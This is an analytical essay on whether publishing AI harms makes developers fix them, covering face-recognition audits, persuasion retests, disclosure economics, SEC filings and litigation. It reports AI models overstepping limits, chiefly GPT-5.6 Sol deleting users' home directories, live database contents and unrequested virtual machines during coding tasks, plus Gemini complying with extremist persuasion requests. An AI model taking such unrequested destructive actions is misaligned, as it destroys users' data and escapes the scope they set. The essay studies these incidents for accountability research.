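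A better score on this test also does not necessarily mean less harm. The companies could have tuned their services to these particular faces, since the original paper explained how to rebuild the set. The US standards agency NIST later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM's effort to fix the published problem also created a new one, because it assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

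IBM also published its own error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.46%, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its service gave with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. Both numbers can be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have badly underestimated how often the service misclassified these women.

### Persuasion on extreme topics

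A more recent audit had less uniform results. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had published tests of whether leading language models would try to persuade people of harmful positions. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had improved and almost never complied with requests to persuade people on the extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor, complying with almost any such request without a jailbreak.

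All three companies could have read the first results, so publication was not enough to make a developer fix the problem. It may still have helped at OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies work constantly on getting their models to refuse harmful requests, so GPT and Claude might have improved just as much if FAR.AI had published nothing. Researchers could test this by measuring how the same models changed on harmful requests that no outsider had publicised. If refusals rose equally there, the publicity probably made little difference.

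Gemini's decline doesn't show that publication backfired either. Google might have trained Gemini 3 Pro to follow instructions more closely for reasons unrelated to the publication, and made it more willing to write propaganda as a side effect.

Commercial incentives may explain why every company named in Gender Shades improved, while Google did not improve in the persuasion retest. Customers pay for accurate face-analysis software, so the companies had a reason to fix their errors even without disclosure, but few people choose a chatbot because it refuses to argue for terrorism. The retest also measured whether models would attempt persuasion, not whether anyone changed their mind, so the improvement in GPT and Claude is only indirect evidence of less harm.

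### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

In July 2026 a developer's warning came before the harm. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July, after a limited preview that began on 26 June. The next day the flagship model, Sol, deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an investor in AI companies, before he stopped the process. The deletion happened during a cleanup task in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026).

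*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes two more cases. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost the contents of a live database when the model ran destructive tests on it. Joey Kudish said the model finished the job correctly, then began a cleanup nobody had requested and deleted files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had described this kind of behaviour. OpenAI said that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, and sometimes assumed that anything not explicitly forbidden was allowed. In one internal case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server). Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, shut down their active processes and deleted working files. OpenAI said such behaviour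 was rare in absolute terms and advised people to supervise the model's coding, especially on long tasks.

This warning was candid and specific, and OpenAI had put a version of it among the main points of the preview system card two weeks earlier. But it was easy to miss even there, because it came in a long technical document, in the last sentence of a point that opened with the models' skill at cybersecurity. Most people would have first seen OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which covered the model's abilities, safeguards and prices. The announcement did not mention deletions or overreach, and referred readers to the system card for further safety results. An ordinary programmer would probably not have known about the problem.

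The same programmer would have seen a different warning in Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, Codex works in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current project, and has to ask before it does certain things. Users can turn this off with a setting whose technical name includes the word "danger", and OpenAI's documentation says that the setting removes the boundaries on files and network access. Shumer acknowledged using full access, so he had some notice that the setting was risky. But the documentation was written before the launch and could not have told him that the new model was more likely to misuse that access.

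The system card's advice to supervise might not have saved his files either. Shumer was watching closely enough to stop the process partway through, but a computer can delete thousands of files in seconds. Telling users to keep the sandbox on and make backups would have been more useful.

OpenAI does sometimes put warnings where users will see them. It attaches an orange "Elevated risk" label to some settings.

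OpenAI puts a label on the setting that gives Codex internet access, explaining how hidden instructions on a web page could hijack the model. OpenAI could use a similar label to tell people who switch on full access that the current model sometimes deletes things it was not asked to delete.

Users' own complaints had a much more visible effect. On 16 July, six days after Shumer lost his files, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, explained the fault in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Sol tried to point HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal files, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had turned off both the sandbox and an automatic review of risky commands. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes Sottiaux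 as saying such incidents happened "extremely rarely" and promising new safeguards and a detailed post-mortem.

Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI responded with new instructions to the model, stricter checks on deletion commands, and further training. OpenAI had known about the general tendency before the launch, but seems to have made these repairs only after customers' data losses became public. The repairs may not have solved the wider problem. The user lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that the later GPT-6 Sol had wrecked a server at a cost of more than $10,000, though this is one person's account.

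The case suggests that a warning in a system card is a weak substitute for a safer default or a fix. It is a poor test of whether warnings work in general, because programmers who read the system card and left the sandbox on would have had nothing to report, so they do not appear in any incident database.

### Developers' own figures over time

If publishing a figure pushes a company to improve it, the figure should get better in later reports. OpenAI's reports allow a partial check. In October 2025, OpenAI published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users and promised to add emotional reliance to its standard tests. The GPT-5.6 system card includes tests of emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, so publication may at least have helped keep the subject in OpenAI's tests.

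In the card, OpenAI also forecasts how often the model will break its rules in ordinary use. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final answer to each, and uses software to label the results. Unacceptable answers about mental health fell from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI compared many categories and treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. If there were 20 categories and no real changes, about two would still pass that test.

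Readers can compare two models within one card, but they can't yet see whether the rate has fallen since OpenAI began publishing it. OpenAI had changed its method so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly check that card's forecasts against what later happened. It said it would prioritize making such checks possible in future.

Even a long, consistent series of error rates would not show whether disclosure had reduced errors. OpenAI had started to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before it explained the problem, so the explanation can't have caused the withdrawal. OpenAI might have acted because it expected to have to explain the problem, but a chart of error rates would look the same whether or not it did.

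### What documentation leaves out

Another approach is to compare what developers write about their systems with what later goes wrong. Rao and colleagues did this for model cards, which are similar to system cards. According to Allmendinger and colleagues' summary, developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation compared with how often these appear in recorded incidents. Documentation can hardly help people avoid a harm it doesn't mention. But better coverage would not be enough, since users lost their files even though the GPT-5.6 card mentioned the relevant harm.

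Companies that have not disclosed a type of risk rarely do so after an incident. In the financial filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, these companies disclosed the risk by their next regular filing, or reported the incident separately, only about 9% of the time.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may simply have priced in the risk. But if falling share prices help make companies careful, as they may have done in mining, a general warning could give a company some protection without making anyone safer.

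### How to measure the effect of publication

A convincing study would need a comparison group. If reporting duties start at different times in different places, the places where they haven't started yet could serve as one, as happened with data breach laws.

This would work well for systems that differ from place to place. Suppose several countries required hospitals to publish how often their AI transcription tools add false information to medical records, starting in different years. Researchers could check a random sample of records in every country from the beginning, so they would not have to rely on the hospitals' own reports.

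Comparing states with and without a disclosure law would work less well for ChatGPT or Claude. A developer that improves its model because of a New York law will usually release the improved model in Texas too, so both states would get safer and the law would appear to have had no effect. The existing laws in California, New York and the EU would also be a poor test of public disclosure, because they mainly require reports to government.

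For widely used models, a better experiment would vary which harms are publicly disclosed. An independent auditor could test six developers' models for eight kinds of harm, giving 48 combinations of developer and harm. It could give each developer all of its own results in private, publish a randomly chosen half of the 48, and repeat the tests a year later. If the published half improved more, publication would have had an effect beyond that of a confidential warning. An organisation like FAR.AI could run a small version without any new law.

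Repairing a published harm might also reduce an unpublished one, which would make publication look less effective than it was. Developers might move staff from unpublished problems to published ones, which would widen the gap between the two halves without any overall gain. The auditor could check for this shift by leaving a few developers out of publication altogether. The auditor would also have to exclude from the test any danger that users urgently needed to know about.

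Warnings to users are easier to test, because a company can show different warnings to different people at random. For two weeks, OpenAI could show half of Codex's users a plain warning about deletions beside the full-access setting, and show the other half the existing text. It would quickly learn whether the warning persuaded more people to keep the sandbox on, but learning whether it prevented data loss would take many more people. If one user in 10,000 lost files during the trial and the warning halved that rate, OpenAI would need roughly 470,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few academic researchers could recruit that many programmers, so AI developers are best placed to find out whether their warnings work.

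## Would developers disclose without being made to?

Governments forced mine owners and water suppliers to publish their failures, but AI developers mostly have a choice. Economists have a well-known argument that a company with this choice would disclose even bad news, provided its customers draw the right conclusion from silence.

### Why silence should unravel

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose five companies sell chatbots worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer, depending on how safe they are. Each company knows its own chatbot's value and can prove it. Buyers know the five values but not which value belongs to which chatbot, so they pay the average for any chatbot whose maker stays silent.

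If all five companies stay silent, buyers pay the average value of 60 for each chatbot. The maker of the best one can get 100 by proving its value, so it does. The other four are worth 50 on average, so the maker of the one worth 80 discloses too. The average then falls to 40, so the maker of the one worth 60 discloses, and then to 30, so the maker of the one worth 40 does the same. Buyers can then work out that the last chatbot is worth 20, even though its maker has disclosed nothing.

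Disclosure is rarely free, though. The company has to pay for tests, and rivals may learn something from the results. If disclosing costs 15, the process stops early:

| Best chatbot still silent | Price if its maker stays silent | Price after disclosing, minus the cost | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 85 | Discloses |
| 80 | 50 | 65 | Discloses |
| 60 | 40 | 45 | Discloses |
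| 40 | 30 | 25 | Stays silent |

The maker of the worst chatbot also stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with only 5. Buyers pay 30 for either undisclosed chatbot, so whoever buys the worst one overpays by 10. If disclosure cost 25, the maker of the chatbot worth 60 would stay silent too.

The result also depends on how suspicious buyers are. If they assumed that any chatbot whose maker disclosed nothing was the worst and paid only 20 for it, the maker of the one worth 40 would disclose even at a cost of 15, because it would be left with 25 instead of 20.

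### Ignorance and misplaced trust

The argument assumes that every company knows how safe its product is. Another economist, Ronald Dye, pointed out in 1985 that a silent company may have nothing to report. Suppose there are ten chatbots, two of each value, and only one maker in each pair has tested its product. The five companies that haven't tested have no results to disclose, so they stay silent. The makers of the tested chatbots worth 40 and 20 can stay silent too, because buyers can't tell them from the untested companies. The seven chatbots whose makers stay silent are worth about 51 on average, so both makers do better by saying nothing, even though disclosure is free.

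This rewards companies for not looking for problems. A company that suspects its chatbot is one of the bad ones can get the same 51 without testing it. The company also saves the cost of the tests and has no damaging results for an employee to leak. Buyers can penalise this only if they know which companies have looked. Anthropic gave readers that kind of information when it reported how many test transcripts it had searched for break-ins.

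Voluntary disclosure also requires buyers to be suspicious enough when a seller says nothing, and many people aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, and how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to believe.

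The buyer of a bad used car finds out when it breaks down, but chatbot users seldom find out about problems that a developer didn't disclose. If a system card gives no figure for emotional dependence, its readers may never learn what the figure would have been. They may not even notice the omission, because a chatbot's safety has many separate measures, and a company can publish excellent results on hacking without reporting any on medical advice.

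Finally, the process works through what buyers will pay. Most people who search on Google would not pay less for it, if they paid at all, after learning that a change to its algorithms had lost Turkish news sites their readers. So even fully informed and suspicious buyers give a company little reason to disclose harm to others.

### What a developer gains and loses by publishing

An AI developer has several commercial reasons to keep a harm quiet. A customer who learns that one model deletes files may buy another. Investors may offer less money in the next funding round, and a company preparing to list its shares has a particular reason to avoid bad publicity. Bad news can also reduce a developer's influence with legislators. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that these incentives may stop companies from thoroughly studying or publicising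 findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Fear of lawsuits is another motive.

Rivals can also use a published finding without doing the research themselves. If a developer spends a year learning why its agents escape from tests and publishes the answer, its competitors can fix the same fault in a week. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a study from April 2025 in which people at self-driving car companies said they were reluctant to share crash data because they regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage.

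Developers also have commercial reasons to publish. A hospital or bank may trust a supplier more if it admits to faults before the customer finds them. Researchers like to publish, so a company that lets them can recruit more easily. Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. A reputation for candour also makes a company's good news more believable. A prominent researcher at Anthropic told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything.

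The benefits of voluntary disclosure mostly take years to build up, while lost sales and hostile headlines are immediate. The benefits are also largest for companies whose customers are well informed. A bank's procurement team can refuse to sign a contract until it learns a product's error rates, but a teenager with a free account has no such leverage.

### What companies tell investors

Outsiders cannot easily measure what companies keep to themselves, because they would have to know about it already. Two studies from late 2026 therefore started with incidents the press had reported and checked whether the companies involved mentioned them to investors.

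*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) uses companies' filings with the SEC, the US securities regulator. It explains that companies must set out their most significant risks in a section of their annual filing, the 10-K. False or incomplete statements can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. Filing is compulsory, but each company judges for itself which AI risks are important enough to include.

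Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the right type of risk for most system failures but for almost no harms to society. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%).

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, applied a stricter test. They took 307 incidents involving 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's filings from the following 12 months for the incident itself. They found only four. For three more, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly describing what had happened. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and this language matched both in only 84 cases. For the remaining 22, the filings contained nothing related. To check that their searches weren't missing disclosures, they read every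 relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures.

Allmendinger and colleagues found general warnings for half of their incidents, while Chincholikar and Chawla found them for nine in ten. Most of the gap probably comes from how closely a warning had to match the incident. If Chincholikar and Chawla had counted only warnings that matched both the technology and the harm, 30% of their incidents would have had a related disclosure of any kind. Both studies found that companies almost never report a specific incident, but the studies overlap heavily. Both used the AI Incident Database, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft feature prominently in both.

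The few incidents that companies disclosed were mostly expensive or had led to formal legal or regulatory action. The property website Zillow reported a financial impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its self-driving car business, Cruise. More serious harm did not clearly make disclosure more likely. Companies disclosed two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, but with so few disclosures the study could have missed quite a large difference.

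Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents whose type of risk went undisclosed in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The details are not a very good fit for the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, though the overall decline looks like it. Companies began to disclose many types of risk at about the same time, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When a company started to disclose a type of risk, it had had an incident of that type in the previous year only 6% of the time. Companies seem to have responded more to general concern about AI than to their own failures. Since the start of 2024, 96% of harms to society have still gone undisclosed.

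In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in which an AI system failed or proved unsafe, the matching passages in the filings mentioned harm only to the company, through fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation.

Companies have one financial reason to warn investors, even in general terms. Jiang and others found smaller share-price reactions when a company had already disclosed the risk.

Neither study covers OpenAI or Anthropic, because they were private companies and did not file with the SEC. OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any company in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample except Alphabet. A stock market listing would put OpenAI under a disclosure duty for the first time, though the public would not necessarily learn much about harm from what it disclosed.

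### Why silence is usually legal

Both studies warn against reading these numbers as evidence of widespread lawbreaking. US companies only have to disclose risks that are material to investors. For an event that may or may not happen, materiality depends on how likely it is and how much it would cost. A 10% chance of a $50 million fine is an expected loss of $5 million. That could decide a start-up's future, but investors in a company with $300 billion in revenue would hardly notice it.

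Tesla had warned of the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, Amazon before about 5% of its 150, and Apple before about 17% of its 72. Many of Tesla's incidents involved driver-assistance features in the cars it sells. AI failures threaten Tesla's main business more directly than they threaten online shopping or phones, which may explain some of the difference.

The incident databases also record allegations, some of which may be false. US law is more lenient toward a company that leaves out something it should have included than toward one that makes a misleading statement. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though the SEC can still enforce its requirements. A company takes a bigger risk if it says that something might happen when it already has. Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges of this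 kind over the misuse of users' data, and an appeals court let investors proceed with similar claims. Other courts apply the standard for such claims more narrowly, and the Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

These rules could discourage a company from giving a detailed warning. Private investors can't sue over an omission alone, but a company that gives a warning has to make sure it stays true.

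The alternative is double materiality, which combines financial materiality with impact materiality. The EU uses it for its sustainability reporting standards. Under this approach, Alphabet might have had to report the effect of its search changes on news outlets, whether or not the changes cost it anything. But these standards cover ten topics, such as climate change, workers and consumers, and none is specific to AI. Companies also judge which effects are material, and Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies are less likely to recognise harm to affected communities than harm to workers or consumers.

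Governments could instead make harm to others expensive. The EU can fine the largest online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and its AI Act allows fines of up to 7% for prohibited uses of AI. Investors would want to know about a serious risk of losing 6% of turnover, so existing US rules would require the company to disclose it. Readers would learn about the risk of a fine, but not necessarily how many people the company had harmed.

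*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, drawing on its 2023 rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require a company to compensate many customers or otherwise put things right for them, and losing access to another company's essential model. A clear list would make it harder for companies to hide incidents behind general language. But every example is mainly a problem for the company or its customers, so the list would probably leave out the harms that filings now cover worst. The SEC has so far declined to adopt special rules for AI.

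Partnership on AI found in 2026 that developers voluntarily report some security incidents, which helps others detect threats sooner, but often overlook wider harm to users and society. Developers also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about other aspects of safety. One likely reason is that a security flaw threatens the developer as well as its users.

### A ranking that shames the silent

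If people overlook missing information, somebody could point it out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this by asking developers 100 questions about their models and publishing their scores. Developers get a point for each question they answer properly, even if the answer is embarrassing, and no point if they don't answer.

The index had some effect at first. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the organisers asked companies to submit their own reports. Wan and colleagues say that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. The average score fell back to 40 in 2025, though some questions had become harder. Six of the 13 companies scored that year did not prepare a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. The score of one of these companies, the French developer Mistral, fell by 37 points. Some companies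 also withdrew information they used to publish. For example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much energy it used to train its model.

In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest score the index has recorded, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM and the next two highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This roughly fits the theory, since business customers can ask hard questions and switch to another developer. But these three companies also differ from companies like OpenAI in other ways. They may have less to lose if a rival learns how they train their models, and IBM may just have put more work into its report.

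The five members of the Frontier Model Forum on the list (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all placed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If that's right, a ranking can ensure a minimum level of disclosure without getting the largest companies to reveal much.

The index only indirectly measures how openly companies disclose harms, because many of its questions concern how companies build their models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which lists OpenAI's score on each question, gives the company one point out of 29 for data and computing power. OpenAI earned the point by naming the program that collects web pages and explaining how website owners can block it. A company could reasonably keep the size of its training data secret and still be frank about harm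 to users, but most companies also disclosed little about their models' effects.

### Safety research that stays inside

Companies also leave some of their safety research unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company did more safety work than outsiders might guess, much of it on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, but had not published most of it. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects this and other accounts, which don't all agree. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its work relevant to extreme risks, but that colleagues might feel more pressure than Gao did. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled meeting resistance on several projects that would have drawn attention to such risks.

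A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. This closely matches the rule one of Sun's sources later attributed to Chris Lehane. Neither the researcher nor Sun's source is named, so they could be the same person, but the researcher's remark predates the controversy over Lehane.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse by comparison.

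Many results go unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a researcher may reasonably use that time to fix the next model instead. Some work is too minor to interest anyone else, and some would help attackers. The essay says such reasons probably explain most unpublished safety research, but it treats companies' motives as much less certain than the fact that they hold research back.

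The papers that companies do publish leave large gaps. Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five leading AI companies and six US universities published from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medicine and finance. The companies increasingly focused their research on training and testing models before release.

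Concealment is not the only possible explanation, because the universities' figure was just 6%, and academics have no product to protect. But they can't see how people use the companies' chatbots. The gap in research could therefore arise because companies avoid the subject despite having the data, while universities lack the data to study it. The figures also predate OpenAI's estimates of distress and Anthropic's study of disempowerment, so the companies' share may have risen since.

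### Employees who talk

Employees may disclose information that their company withholds. Unnamed OpenAI staff told Reuters what the company had known about the German wiki, and others told journalists about studies it had shelved.

The possibility of a leak gives a company a reason to disclose a harm itself. Suppose that disclosing the harm cuts the value of a product from 80 to 60, but that the value falls to 30 if an employee exposes it, because customers also learn that the company hid it. Silence then pays on average only if the chance of exposure is below 40%. A company that expects its staff to talk may therefore publish first. Anything that makes staff more afraid to talk weakens this incentive, even if nobody was about to leak anything.

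This is one reason a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 matters for disclosure. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved.

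The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that it provided no further details. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

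In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time. They worry that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They argue that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" if behaviour that was normal a month earlier can get someone fired.

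Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a written policy while doing what their colleagues regularly did. OpenAI may have reasons not to discuss individual employees in public, but its statement does little to help other staff avoid the same mistake.

Every developer needs confidentiality rules to stop employees from sharing users' conversations, model weights or the details of an unrepaired flaw. But a rule against sharing "sensitive information" can also cover a finding that is merely embarrassing, and staff who are unsure what the term includes will probably share less than the rules allow. A clearer policy would list what employees must never share, and let them give named outside evaluators anything else that is relevant to a harm or an incident.

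OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, published three weeks before the dismissals became public, depends on staff being willing to flag incidents. OpenAI could quite easily show whether they still do so by publishing how many cases employees flag each month and how many it decides not to disclose. A sharp drop in flagged cases after October would be a warning that people had stopped speaking up.

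## Does the fear of lawsuits and investigations keep harms internal?

An employee who flags a harm creates a record that a court may later order the company to hand over. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can help prevent the next incident, but can also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. A company can reduce this legal risk by keeping the finding to itself, or by never doing the research.

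### One study in an American court

Suppose a company's researchers follow 5,000 teenagers who use its chatbot and find that the heaviest users became more isolated over six months. The company doesn't publish the study. A year later, the parents of a teenager who harmed himself sue the company.

The company might argue that the study is privileged because a lawyer was involved. Privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make the email privileged. The National Association of Attorneys General says privilege can extend to outside experts who help a lawyer give legal advice. It also describes a case in which a court refused to protect documents that a defendant had made with Claude on his own initiative. So if a researcher asks a chatbot whether a finding could get the company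 sued, that conversation may become evidence too.

A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but usually not ones it would have produced anyway. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had overseen the work, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. The rule probably would not protect a study that a product team commissioned to improve a chatbot, though the lawyer's memo on what the study means for the company's liability would probably stay private.

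The parents' lawyers don't need to know that the study exists. In discovery they can ask for everything the company has on how its chatbot affects minors, as long as the request is relevant and proportionate. If the company deletes the study to keep it out of court, the judge can tell the jury to assume that it was unfavourable. But judges often let companies keep documents confidential before trial, and most cases settle, so the parents' lawyers may be the only outsiders who ever read the study.

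The rule against hearsay usually keeps statements made outside court out of a trial, but it does not apply when one side offers the other side's own statements. For a company, these include its blog posts and what employees write about their own work while employed there. If a researcher wrote "we're hurting these kids" in a message, the jury could therefore see it, although the judge can exclude it if it would be much more prejudicial than useful.

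The study could prove that the company knew of the risk. That makes negligence easier to show, and it matters even more for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and come on top of compensation. To win them in California, plaintiffs must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A senior manager must also have been responsible for the conduct or approved it, so a study that only a junior researcher saw would be weaker evidence than one that an executive read and ignored.

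Companies may also worry that a repair will be taken as an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures as evidence of negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as rebutting a company's claim that no repair was possible.

| Evidence | Does Rule 407 keep it out? |
|---|---|
| The original study | No |
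| A safeguard added before the teenager was hurt | No |
| A safeguard added afterwards | Yes, as proof of negligence or a defect |
| An internal analysis of what went wrong | Usually not, because most federal courts don't treat an analysis as a safety measure |

The company can therefore fix its chatbot with fairly little legal risk, but it takes more risk by writing down why the chatbot needed fixing. State courts have their own rules, and California's does not exclude evidence of later repairs when the plaintiff relies on strict liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California's courts.

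### Why hiding the study can cost more

A company generally has to warn users about serious dangers it knows or should know about. If the chatbot company had told parents clearly that heavy use was linked to isolation, the family would have had a weaker claim that nobody warned them. They could still have argued that the company should have designed a safer chatbot. A warning also has to reach the people at risk, so a sentence deep in a system card would probably give the company little legal protection.

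Staying silent about harms can also create liability. According to Merken and Scarcella, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI by concealing known dangers. General Motors hid a deadly fault in its ignition switches from regulators and customers, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges, on top of what it paid the victims.

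Suppose publishing the study would cost the chatbot company $10 million in claims. If the company hides the study and a court later uncovers it, claims and punitive damages come to $50 million. Hiding the study is cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. A company that expects lawsuits, and therefore discovery, should probably publish.

But the company could do even better by not running the study. If the families would have a 10% chance of winning $10 million without it, the company would lose $1 million on average. The duty to warn of risks that a company *should* know about is meant to remove this advantage, but plaintiffs will find it hard to prove what a study would have shown. Fear of lawsuits may therefore discourage new research more than it discourages publishing existing research.

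The best evidence that fear of lawsuits and investigations keeps harms internal comes from computer security. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers often steer the investigation so that as much of it as possible stays privileged. Some tell the investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations. This makes it harder for the company to learn from the breach, and can keep even its own staff from fully understanding the harm. The interviews can't show how often this happens.

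### What happened to Meta's research

Meta, which owns Instagram, is the best-documented example of a technology company whose own research became evidence against it. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of teenagers on Instagram. According to one slide, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Meta complained, fairly, that the press had misrepresented the research, but it could have explained the figure properly by publishing it first.

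Discovery later revealed a 2020 study Meta ran with the research company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. One employee compared this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about their research on cigarettes. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. That is possible, since people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do.

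In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to block or limit findings that might expose the company to liability. The district was suing Meta over harm to young users and wanted to see the advice. Attorney-client privilege does not cover legal advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud, and Williams applied this exception. Meta said that these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any research.

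The ruling concerned evidence and did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone. It is still the clearest sign that fear of lawsuits can affect what researchers write down, and it also shows that bringing in lawyers to control research can backfire.

Two juries reached verdicts against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for harming her mental health as a child. The evidence included an unpublished Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that parents' supervision had little to do with whether teenagers could control their use of social media. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%.

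A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state argued that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta's internal knowledge mattered because it could be compared with its public reassurances. A company that had published its research would have been harder to accuse of hiding it.

Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. Even the larger sum is less than a day of Meta's revenue, though thousands of similar claims were pending. Other companies could conclude from these cases that they should publish the harms they find or that they should stop looking for them, and the verdicts alone don't show which they have concluded.

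### Suits that quote AI developers

AI developers have already made many public statements that plaintiffs can quote. In August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This was useful information for parents, but a plaintiff could also offer it as evidence that OpenAI knew of the weakness.

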